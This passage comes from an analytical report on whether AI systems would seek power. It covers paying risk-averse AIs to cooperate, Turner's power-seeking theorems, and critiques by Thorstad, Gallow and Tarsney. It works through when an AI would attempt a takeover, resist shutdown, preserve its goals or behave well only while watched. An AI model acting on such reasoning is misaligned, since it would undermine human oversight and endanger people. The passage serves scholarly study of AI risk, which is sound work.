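Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose training AI systems to have preferences of this shape and then paying them to cooperate. Their target is a utility function over wealth *w* of the form

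*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*αw*)

where a larger *α* means that returns diminish faster. In their running example, *α* is 0.01 per dollar, so the AI's remaining dissatisfaction halves with about every $69. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning it an arbitrarily large fortune, and that humans have a 51 per cent chance of keeping their promise to pay it. Rebellion is then worth 0.5, and a promise of *x* dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)). The promise becomes the better option at about $394. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, that comes to a wage of roughly ten cents a day. A linear agent with the same beliefs would want about 98 per cent of the universe.

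The AI could be much less cautious and still be affordable. With an *α* 10,000 times smaller, it would be almost indifferent to risk in gambles over $1,000, and its cooperation would cost about $3.94 million, or some $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill think a day of superintelligent labour would be worth much more than that. They also warn against too much caution, because an extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than accept a 51 per cent chance of $394 for honest work.

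The proposal aims to work even if training gives the AI a final goal that nobody wanted. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, can always turn another dollar into the same number of paperclips, and knows this. If it is rational, it will value each extra dollar as much as the last, just as it does with paperclips. Training it to be cautious with money must then change its goal, its beliefs or its rationality. Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that the goal would change, because an irrational or badly mistaken AI would do poorly in the rest of its training. The AI might still want paperclips, but a few would satisfy it almost as well as a vast number.

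### Would the caution hold?

Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge the most obvious gap in the proposal. An AI that is almost certain to win a rebellion risks little by rebelling, and no payment will restrain it if it is more confident of winning than of being paid. They hope to make deals with weaker AI systems first and use those systems' labour to make the stronger ones safe. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that paying weaker systems to behave would also prevent the failed rebellions, or "warning shots", that might alert people in time. The reply was that an AI that accepted payment to reveal its misalignment would provide a similar warning without the damage, though this works only if the AI accepts the offer.

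Caution can also make an AI dangerous. Thornley and MacAskill describe a risk-averse AI that cares only about human welfare and might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of something even worse. They therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximizing welfare, and favour AI systems that follow instructions within constraints. For such an AI, the catastrophe to avoid would be serious disobedience.

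Developers can safely train an AI only on small gambles, but the proposal depends on how it would act when a gamble could win it control of the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to choose cautiously when the stakes were low, then tested it with astronomically high stakes. Much, but not all, of the caution carried over.

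Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried a different method on four models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the line "I am risk-averse, not timid". They then trained each model, without showing it the description, to respond like a copy that had been shown it. The training covered open-ended situations in areas such as personal finance and charity, and left out the menus of numerical gambles used in the test.

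In one test question, a model with $70,000 in the bank chooses between two gambles. One gives an 86 per cent chance of winning $28,000, and the other a 78 per cent chance of winning $890,000. If the model loses either gamble, it loses the whole $70,000. The second gamble's average gain is nearly 50 times as large, but the target character takes the first because it is less likely to end in ruin.

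Both Gemma models learned to choose almost as their teachers did, while the Qwen models improved much less. But when Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of the questions, for example by replacing numbers with words such as "likely", the best Qwen versions made the target choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time on average, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for versions trained directly on test-style questions. For the Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down favourable gambles in every question designed to check for this. All four models came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, an unintended effect. These results are encouraging about how models answer questions, but the money was imaginary and no model had a real opportunity to seize power.

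### One open-ended preference among many

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many satiable preferences will still be insatiable if it has even one insatiable preference. Your wish for oxygen is satiable, since you would fight for air if your diving gear failed but you don't stockpile canisters at home. Your wish to make the world better may have no such limit, and in that case your preferences as a whole have no limit either. Training seems likely to give an AI many strange and complicated preferences, and the more it has, the more likely at least one is open-ended. Once the others are satisfied, the AI will put all the remaining resources toward that one.

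This argument shows that the AI would always have a use for more. Whether it would risk what it already has depends on how much weight the open-ended preference carries, and a simple calculation (again the author's own) shows how much is needed. Suppose that getting everything it wants is worth 1 to the AI, and that the open-ended preference makes up a share *w* of this. The best alternative to takeover satisfies all the other preferences but does nothing for the open-ended one, so it is worth 1 − *w*. If failure leaves the AI with nothing, a takeover that succeeds with probability *p* is worth *p*. The AI therefore attempts it only if *w* is greater than 1 − *p*. With a 50 per cent chance of success, the open-ended preference has to outweigh all the others combined. At 99 per cent, it needs just over a hundredth of the total weight, and if the chance of failure is one in a million, it needs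 just over a millionth.

So Yudkowsky and Soares are right about an AI that is almost certain to succeed at a takeover and gives up nothing else by trying, which is the kind of superintelligence they have in mind. Even if many of such an AI's preferences are already satisfied, that gives people little protection, because the AI can also satisfy them after the takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to how people treat chimpanzees. Many people care about chimpanzees, but people still clear their forests for land and wood.

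If an AI's takeover attempt might fail, whether it tries depends largely on whether its open-ended preference has diminishing returns. Suppose that its satiable preferences are together worth 1, and that it also values each star it controls at a millionth of that. If the value per star never diminishes, 100 billion stars are worth 100,000 times as much as everything else the AI wants, so it would risk all its other satisfactions on a chance of success of little more than one in 100,000. Now suppose that the first star is worth a millionth but each further one is worth slightly less, and the total never exceeds a thousandth. The AI still always wants another star, but it won't attempt a takeover unless its chance of success is above 99.9 per cent.

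Mallen raises a similar worry about his own proposal. If 90 per cent of an AI's motivation takes little to satisfy and 10 per cent is ambitious, then satisfying the first part could leave the ambitious part to determine nearly everything the AI does. But he adds that the satisfied motives would still give the AI a strong reason to avoid getting caught. By the calculation above, that AI would wait until its chance of success was better than 90 per cent.

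## What do the theorems about optimal policies prove?

The pi calculator and the paperclip maker are single examples, so a critic can object that someone picked them to make a point. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied what perfect planners do across all possible goals. Their theorems are the best-known attempt to express instrumental convergence in mathematics. Later papers extended them to agents that plan badly and to agents that learn their goals in training.

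### Two rooms and a shutdown state

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. The world has a finite number of possible states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent collects at each step it spends there. Later rewards are discounted at a rate *γ* between 0 and 1, so a reward *t* steps away counts for *γ*^*t* of its size. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more discounted reward. The reward function represents the agent's goal, which Turner and colleagues vary while holding the world fixed.

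In their main example, the agent starts at a fork with three one-way exits. One leads to a shutdown state that the agent can never leave. Another leads to a room on the left with two corners. The agent can stay in one corner indefinitely, but if it visits the other, it must return to the first immediately. The last exit leads to a room on the right with two corners, and the agent can stay in either.

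Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × average of [*V*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*, *γ*) is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects starting from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't control which state it starts in. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without bound as the agent becomes more patient.

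Suppose that every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, because the agent can receive only that state's reward. A corner of the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers. The left-hand corner where the agent can stay has a power of about 0.58 for a very patient agent, because the agent can be in the other corner only every second step.

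This is close to power in the broad sense, except that it assumes perfect planning. Turner and colleagues point out that, by this definition, you have the power to win the lottery even if you have no idea which ticket to buy, because some policy has you buying the winning one. In an appendix, they offer a version that averages over the policies the agent knows how to find.

### What "most" means

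The ranking of the rooms depends on which goals we average over. If we were certain that the agent wanted only to be in the shutdown state, that state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues avoid deciding which goals are likely by comparing each reward function with its rearrangements, which assign the same rewards to different states.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with Pac-Man. Pac-Man can turn left and die to a ghost, or turn right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose he values these three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0, in some order. Death gets the 10 in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit gets it in the other four. The same count holds for any three different numbers, so most rearrangements of any such goal favour staying alive.

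In the 2021 theorems, "most" means only that at least as many rearrangements favour one side as the other, so even an equal split counts as "most". This definition also weights every rearrangement equally, though Turner and colleagues note that people might specify some far more often than others.

### The theorems

According to the first theorem, states with more options have more power. Suppose that, after we relabel the states, everything the agent could do from one state matches something it could do from another. The second state then has at least as much power under most rearrangements of any reward function. In the example, the agent on the left can stay in one corner or go back and forth between the two corners. On the right, it can do both of these things and can also stay in the second corner.

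The second theorem applies when one action leads to a region that contains a copy of the region another action leads to, and the agent can enter those regions only through those actions. The first action is then optimal for most rearrangements. Turning right at the fork therefore tends to beat turning left, at every discount rate. For any reward function that makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching states in the two rooms makes right strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so those that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right.

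For shutdown, Turner and colleagues rely on a related result about agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future, and so ignore delay. If such an agent can reach several states where it could stay for ever, it tends not to end up in any given one of them. Shutdown is one of these states, and because the agent can't leave it, the agent tends to avoid entering it at all. The result would apply equally to the exact centre of a room, and Turner and colleagues themselves say that a robot would tend not to sit idle on that particular spot. Agents in the model tend to avoid shutdown only because it is one outcome among many, which is also true of every other single outcome.

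Keeping options open can also make an agent careful. Turner and colleagues describe a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase strictly reduces what the robot can bring about later, so optimal policies tend not to break it immediately. In many choices, neither option leads to a region that contains a copy of the other's, so the theorems don't apply. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power.

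### How strong is the pull?

The theorems count the goals for which an agent takes the more powerful option. They don't measure how much it would give up to get it, as a simple model shows (the arithmetic is the author's own). Suppose an agent can either enter a single end state or go to a region with *n* others and settle in whichever it likes best. All the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution. Each of the *n* + 1 states is equally likely to be the best, so the agent chooses the region in *n*/(*n* + 1) of cases. But the value of the region is the expected reward of its best state, which depends on how the rewards are spread out.

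If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the expected value of the largest of *n* rewards is also *n*/(*n* + 1). Under an exponential distribution with an average of 1, most rewards are small but a few are very large, and the expected value of the largest is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*.

| Options in the region | Chance that the agent chooses it over one end state | Expected best, uniform rewards | Expected best, exponential rewards |
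|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 0.909 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.990 | 5.19 |
| 200 | 99.5% | 0.995 | 5.88 |

Going from 100 options to 200 is worth about 0.005 to the first agent and about 0.69 to the second. Doubling the uniform rewards, so that both distributions have the same average, raises the first figure only to 0.01. The two agents choose the region equally often, but the second would give up far more reward to enlarge it.

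If the agent has to choose between a region with 100 options and a separate one with 200, it picks the larger region two thirds of the time under either distribution. If entering the larger region reduces its reward by 0.01, the agent with exponential rewards still picks that region about 66 per cent of the time, but the agent with uniform rewards picks it only about 24 per cent of the time. A penalty of a fiftieth of the average reward is therefore enough to reverse the tendency. The theorems exclude such penalties, because a larger region that carries a penalty or takes longer to reach no longer contains an exact copy of the smaller one.

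Turner and Tadepalli show that even an agent that picks one of Pac-Man's three outcomes at random stays alive two times out of three. That satisfies their definition of a power-seeking tendency, but the agent wouldn't give up anything to survive, because it has no preferences about what happens.

Turner and colleagues prove that a state's power can't exceed the expected reward of the best state in the whole environment, so where rewards have an upper limit, power does too. They also describe a small world where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With uniform rewards, the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions, even though it leads to the more powerful state. This can happen because power is an average over goals, so large gains for a few goals can raise a state's power even when another action is better for most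 of them.

How much an agent gains from power therefore depends on how much better its favourite outcomes are than the ones it can already reach. If an AI has a satiable goal, its best outcomes are nearly equal in value, as in the uniform case. An AI that values every additional galaxy as much as the last resembles the exponential case, or something more extreme. The theorems give no reason to expect one kind of goal over the other, because shuffling rewards between states doesn't change how far apart the rewards are.

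The theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares does deal with amounts, because it compares what a region's resources would add elsewhere with what the agent values in the region itself. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts that a premise about such trade-offs might, if true, establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but objects that it would do so without relying on instrumental convergence. To know whether that premise is true, we would need to know how the agent weighs people against resources, which is the question we started with.

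### Agents that don't plan perfectly

No real system finds the best policy in a complicated world, but Turner and Tadepalli showed that a system can tend towards power without doing so. They replaced optimality with retargetability, the property that also makes satisficers tend towards power. Their result covers decision procedures with adjustable settings, such as a reward function. Such a procedure is retargetable from a small set of outcomes to a larger one if, for every setting that leads it to the small set, *n* distinct rearrangements of that setting lead it to the larger set. They prove that at least *n* times as many settings then favour the larger set as favour the small one. The 2021 paper left open whether more symmetries in the environment would produce a stronger tendency. This result shows that they would, in the sense that a larger share of goals favours power.

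Turner and Tadepalli applied the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. The player can reach far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying in it, so for most choices of screen, a player who wanted to see that screen after 1,000 steps would leave. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no change to the rewards can make it leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, is probably highly retargetable.

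Turner and Tadepalli speculate from this that better training methods will be more retargetable, and so will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. The first claim is plausible, because developers want methods that can train a system for whatever task they choose. The second relies on a count over all settings of the reward function, but developers don't choose settings at random. Turner and Tadepalli say their results are no cause for concern if the AI shares human interests. They would want a map-making robot, for example, to protect itself from being switched off.

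Turner became much more critical of how people applied the theory. In May 2023 he added a warning to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his forum post about the theorems. He still thought the post was beautiful and its narrow technical claims were correct, but he called it "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. In the theorems, the reward function is the agent's goal, but in practice reward is a signal used to adjust a neural network during training. The adjustments shape how the network behaves, but they don't guarantee that it will try to get reward, especially in situations unlike those it trained on.

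The proofs still hold despite Turner's warning, in which he also singles out his follow-up work with Tadepalli as more realistic about rewards. In that paper, Turner and Tadepalli suggest, explicitly as speculation, that a very capable agent may develop its own goals inside the network, and that different reward functions may instil different goals. If so, the training process could be retargetable even though the agent never wants reward as such.

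Thorstad raises a related objection, which he calls the wise fool problem. The arguments assume agents clever enough to overpower humanity despite active opposition, but the models represent those agents' minds with simple forms of reinforcement learning. Psychologists find such models badly incomplete even for humans. Thorstad thinks an agent that can plan a takeover should also be able to represent the reasons against one.

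### Goals that training leaves open

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind tried to account for training in the theory in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider every goal that would have produced the agent's behaviour during training. The agent has learned one of these goals, but its developers can't tell which from that behaviour.

They illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit everything the agent did. When researchers later put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

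Krakovna and Kramar then suppose that the agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. If it carries on, it can reach *n* states that it can revisit repeatedly. It receives the shutdown state's reward only once, so an agent that prefers to shut down must value that state more than any of the other *n*. Swapping the value of shutdown with the value of one of those states makes the agent prefer to carry on. Training never visited any of these states, so the swapped goal is as compatible with the training record as the original. There are *n* such swaps, so for every compatible goal that leads the agent to shut down, at least *n* others lead it to carry on. If the agent learns one of the compatible goals at random, it avoids shutdown with a probability of at least *n*/(*n* + 1). With nine states to revisit, that is at least 90 per cent.

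Krakovna and Kramar list the proof's assumptions: the agent learns a goal, every compatible goal is equally likely, the numbers of states and actions are finite, rewards are never negative, the agent is patient, and no state from training is reachable from the new situation. The result depends most on the assumption of equal likelihood. Together with the last assumption, it means that what the agent learned in training has no bearing on how it values the states it now faces. Developers hope for the opposite, since they train a system on some cases expecting it to treat similar cases similarly.

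Even if every assumption holds, the result only describes how often an agent avoids shutdown. An agent that would rather carry on might still stop when someone tells it to, if resisting had any downside. Neither the proof nor the 2021 theorems account for such a downside.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad mainly criticizes Turner and colleagues, though he expects much of his criticism to apply to their successors. He begins with what he calls *premise shifting*. The theorems give reasons to expect that an AI would resist being switched off. That helps to explain why people might fail to stop an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that an AI would try. On that point, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents.

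Thorstad doubts that the conjecture follows. As Gallow argues, an agent that wants to keep its options open may lose some by disempowering people, since there would be fewer agents left to interact with. Power in the theorems also just means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales would seek it too.

A defender can reply that people threaten the agent's options as long as they can switch it off, so taking the switch away from them would be the kind of move towards more options that the theorems describe. This connects shutdown with human control, but it doesn't show how far the agent would go. Disabling one switch is much easier than disempowering everyone who could build another. The model also contains no other agents for the AI to disempower, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally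 understand if, when or why power-seeking policies would disempower them.

Thorstad's next objection is that the threat may be easy to remove. He replaces the shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states in which the agent does only harmless internal work, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by the second theorem most goals favour going there. Suppose an agent assigns independent random values to 100 final outcomes, one of which is shutdown. It chooses shutdown 1 per cent of the time. If we replace shutdown with 9,900 ways of counting sheep, it ends up in Dreamland 99 per cent of the time. These numbers are the author's own.

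If this would work, engineers have a simple remedy. If it wouldn't, the likely reason is that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this second answer. But it means that we can't judge how attractive a region is by counting its states, and the case against shutdown depended on doing so.

A defender can count only the differences that affect reward. In one of their Montezuma's Revenge examples, Turner and Tadepalli let the reward depend only on the items the player is carrying at the end, so two screens that show the same items have the same value, however different they look. If we count options this way, Dreamland has hardly more than shutdown, while the world outside still has many. This seems to be the best reply to Dreamland, but it requires someone to say which differences a trained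 AI will care about. An AI that cared mainly about whether people were safe, for instance, would see few relevant differences among the many ways of harming them.

The last and most fundamental objection is that an agent acts on the values she has, so other arrangements of those values play no part in her decision. Thorstad calls this the *motivational inertness* of permuted values. He describes an agent in the world with two rooms who values shutdown at 3, each corner of the left-hand room at 2, each corner of the right-hand room at 1 and everything else at 0. She shuts herself down, even though most rearrangements of her values would lead her into one room or the other. For example, she would go right if we swapped the value of shutdown with that of a corner on the right. The theorems could still be informative about her if she might easily have ended up with one of those other arrangements,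 but Thorstad thinks they fall short on this point.

Thorstad gives himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Nobody would infer that he could easily have had these values reversed. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 reduces the share of rearrangements of these values that put helping first from a half to a quarter, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous. He expects that a superintelligence, even with imperfect training data and an imperfect capacity for moral learning, could similarly reliably conclude that shutting itself down would be better than disempowering humanity.

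Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power only "in the absence of prior information", and add that designers usually try to specify a good one. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem gives defenders a stronger reply. Thorstad has shown his values in many situations, but an AI could behave perfectly throughout training and still have any of the rearranged values for situations that training never covered.

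Thorstad's evidence that training does carry over comes from language models. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, which earlier writers often assumed a machine would miss, but it is weaker evidence about the model's motives. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a highly capable system with harmful goals would behave as people wished as long as it expected them to penalize anything else, so it would refuse too. But that argument starts from a system that already has far-reaching harmful goals, and the theorems don't show that training produces them.

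CoinRun partly supports each side. The agent learned the wrong goal, and nobody could have seen this from its behaviour in training. But the goal it learned was closely related to the right one. If it had valued the unfamiliar states at random, it would have had no reason to run to the end of the level rather than stop anywhere else. This counts against treating every compatible goal as equally likely, and so against the figure of *n*/(*n* + 1). It doesn't show that the goals training produces will be safe. An AI that always had to stay switched on to finish its tasks might come to value staying on for its own sake, and that goal would also be closely related to what its developers wanted.

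## What can be predicted when an agent's goals are unknown?

Turner's theorems assume an agent whose goal is to collect rewards state by state. Two philosophers have asked what we could predict if we assumed only that an agent pursues its goals rationally, whatever they are. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the finished version of the draft mentioned earlier, finds weak tendencies that mostly have little to do with power. Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds stronger tendencies, including one that holds for practically every goal. The results are compatible, and much of the difference comes from what an agent can care about in each model.

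### Random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. A "world" is a complete way that history could go. Gallow represents Sia's desires by giving each world a number for how well it would satisfy her, and he treats these numbers as random draws. The expected number is the same for every world, and a world's number is as likely to fall a given amount below it as above it. Knowing one world's number doesn't help us predict another's.

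Gallow makes these assumptions for the sake of argument. He supposes that the agent's desires are random to take seriously Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. He thinks it is a fair objection that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary, but he sets it aside.

Since worlds are complete histories, two different acts never lead to the same world, because the histories differ at least in what Sia did. Gallow calls this a "grand world" decision, and he thinks real agents face such decisions. For example, an AI that loves calculating pi might prefer not to interrupt its work, even if a break would let it turn humanity's atoms into something more useful, and we shouldn't assume that possibility away.

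In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. Any desires that favour act A can be inverted, so that a world that was some distance above average is now the same distance below. The inverted desires favour act B, and they are exactly as likely as the originals. This holds whatever the acts are, even if one is seizing the world's resources and the other is gardening.

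### Three biases

When three or more acts are available, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others. Under Gallow's deliberately weak definition, an act is convergent if Sia chooses it with a probability above 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of available acts. With four acts, a probability of 26 per cent would be enough.

His first bias is towards *leaving less to chance*. Suppose that Sia's desires for all worlds come from the same bell curve. If an act could lead to many different worlds, its expected utility averages over them, so good and bad results tend to cancel out. An act with one certain result has nothing to average, so its value is more often extreme. It is therefore more often the best of the available acts, and also more often the worst. The spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

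√(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²)

where the *p*s are the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to. This is 1 for an act with a certain result and 1/2 for an act with four equally likely results.

The effect is modest. Gallow calculates that Sia would choose a certain act over two such four-way gambles about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if there were no bias. This could not exceed 50 per cent however unpredictable the gambles were, because the certain act has only even odds against either gamble alone. Gallow also proves that Sia chooses each of *n* acts with a probability of at least 1/2^(*n*−1), which is 25 per cent for three acts.

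This bias also may not favour the things on Bostrom's list. Sia may be unable to foresee what she would choose after making herself more intelligent, which counts slightly against doing so. If she is new to the world and disruptive, her survival may make history harder to predict than her destruction would.

The second bias, towards *keeping her desires*, does match an item on the list. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make her choose the first prize. Keeping her desires gets her whichever of two histories she likes better, while changing them gets her one fixed history. If the values she places on the three histories are all drawn from the same bell curve, she keeps her desires two times out of three (this figure is again the report's own; Gallow says only that it is more than half).

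An agent sometimes has to let its desires change to get what it wants. Gallow describes a machine that wants to press a certain button as often as possible, but pressing it will make the machine want to press a different one. Southan, Ward and Semler go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow claims only that preserving them is the more likely choice in a great many decisions, and in his argument Sia judges a change in her desires by the ones she has now.

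The third bias, towards *choices that allow more choices later*, is the closest to power-seeking. Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and she values them independently, the first has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so there is a 90 per cent chance that she waits on the first day. Gallow finds the same bias in two kinds of planner. A *resolute* Sia picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, and most plans begin with waiting. A *sophisticated* Sia predicts what she will want to do at each later stage, so she compares the first prize with the best of the rest.

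### From biases to catastrophe

The third bias may not lead Sia to get rid of people, even if they threaten her future choices, because a world without them might offer her fewer choices. Gallow makes a similar point about disempowering people. The first bias may also work against an attack on humanity. Even if the world became more predictable once people were gone, a plan to remove them would depend on how they fought back, and Sia might find that very hard to predict.

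Gallow also distinguishes allowing more choices from guaranteeing them. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with a round of roulette, so a resolute Sia will probably play. The example depends on the safe option offering no further choices, whereas staying alive usually brings more. It also depends on Sia's desires being random, so she has no special dislike of histories in which she dies. Still, it shows that a bias towards more choices is not always a bias towards survival.

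Gallow's more general point is that being *more likely* to do something is different from being *likely* to do it. If asked for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people favour round numbers, but he is very unlikely to say either. Similarly, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, and still be unlikely to do either. Thorstad adds that an agent can value keeping its options open without valuing it enough to cause a catastrophe. Tarsney observes, however, that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking tendencies in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. We can't tell from the biases Gallow identifies whether the real probability is anywhere near that high.

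### Whole plans and first moves

A reader of Gallow's draft objected that they expected most random agents facing a long series of decisions to begin by improving technology or gathering resources, because this would give them more control later. Gallow replied that two of the biases he had identified conflict here. If gaining power early opens up more choices, more plans will begin that way, but those plans also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He did not know which bias would be stronger. He was confident only that, for any two plans, an agent that picks a complete plan and sticks to it is equally likely to prefer either one.

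The reader replied that we can infer little about how plans begin from even odds between complete plans. Suppose one plan makes a million small changes to the world, and another first improves technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. A random agent is as likely to prefer one as the other, yet nearly all agents might have a favourite plan that begins with improving technology. The reader added that the better technology would still be worth having if we removed both biases by making the world fully predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same.

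Whether it would be depends on how we distribute the random desires, as the following example shows. An agent on a straight road has ten moves. On the first, it either stretches its legs or starts a car. On each of the other nine, it goes forward, goes back or stays put, moving one metre at a time on foot or ten by car. Each first move allows 19,683 journeys. If we give every journey an independent random value, as Gallow does with worlds, the best journey is equally likely to be on foot or by car. But if the agent wants to finish as close as possible to some point, which could be anywhere within 100 metres of the start, the car is better for about 90 per cent of the possible points, because the agent can walk only nine metres.

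So the car offers no advantage when the value of each journey is unrelated to the value of similar journeys, but a large one when the agent has an ordinary goal such as getting somewhere. Several readers of the draft objected to Gallow's independence assumption because we would expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. Gallow replied to one critic that he had used the most natural distribution he could think of, and asked what the right one would be. Another reader thought the only non-arbitrary answer was the distribution of goals that training actually produces, and that nobody had shown it to be dangerous. This seems right, and it weakens both sides, since Gallow's even odds and a count of how many imaginable goals favour power may both fail to apply to real AI systems. In their work on AI risk, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also note that Gallow's result assumes total ignorance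 about an AI's goals, and they treat the force of instrumental convergence arguments as an open question.

### Decision trees

Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree, choosing some branches itself while others are determined by chance. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A "lottery" assigns probabilities to these outcomes, such as 70 per cent to one and 30 per cent to another. At each position in the tree, the agent can bring about certain lotteries through what it does next. It has more power when it has a wider range of lotteries to choose from.

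Tarsney's agent maximizes expected utility and has random goals, but he assumes less about those goals than Gallow does. He assumes that swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a set of goals more or less likely, that no goals are ruled out in advance, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He defines three strengths of convergence. Suppose an agent can choose between two positions, and one ranks higher by some measure. Convergence on that measure is *weak* if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, *strict* if it is more likely to, and *absolute* if it does so with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution of goals that fits his assumptions.

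Tarsney compares four ways of ranking positions by power.

| Notion of power | A position has more power than another if … | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | it offers all the same lotteries, with room to adjust each of them in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | it meets the test for inclusion once we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
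| Permuted interiority | it meets the test for interiority once we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

The argument for inclusion is that extra lotteries can't make an agent worse off, since it can ignore them, and for some goals one of them will be better than anything it had before. With interiority, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others is certain to benefit, because it can take whatever lottery it would have chosen from the narrower position and move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. This result doesn't depend on how the random goals are distributed, so the objection to Gallow's model doesn't apply to it.

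Relabelling lets us compare positions that lead to different outcomes, as Turner's theorems do, but it weakens the results. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives an agent a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, the first lottery matches the one from going up, so going down offers the same lottery plus another. But an agent goes down only if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, and half of random agents do. The extra lottery raises the chance of outcome 2 further, so it appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

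Gallow anticipates results of this kind, noting that if "power" means being able to pursue your ends without incurring any costs, then of course it is useful, but so are birthday candles that cost you nothing. Tarsney grants that his first two results are elementary but points out that they cover several items on the usual lists of instrumental goals. Survival qualifies because a dead agent has only one lottery left, which a living agent could roughly reproduce by doing nothing. Free information qualifies because an agent can always ignore it and act as it would have done before. Money, energy and computing power come close to widening an agent's lotteries in every direction, although Tarsney admits that this takes a good deal of idealization.

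These comparisons work because Tarsney's agents care only about the final outcome. In Gallow's model, a world where Sia survives and does nothing differs from one where she dies, and she might prefer either. Tarsney leaves open what would change if agents also cared about their own actions, for example if they were averse to seeking power. He also concedes that real options will rarely if ever be ranked by inclusion or interiority, since most choices close off some possibilities and open others.

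### What an agent would risk for more power

The result about interiority does tell us something about what an agent would give up. Suppose an agent can stay where it is, in a position worth *U*₀ to it, or try for a more powerful position worth *U*₁. The attempt fails with probability *p* and leaves it with a bad outcome worth *L*. The agent does best to try if

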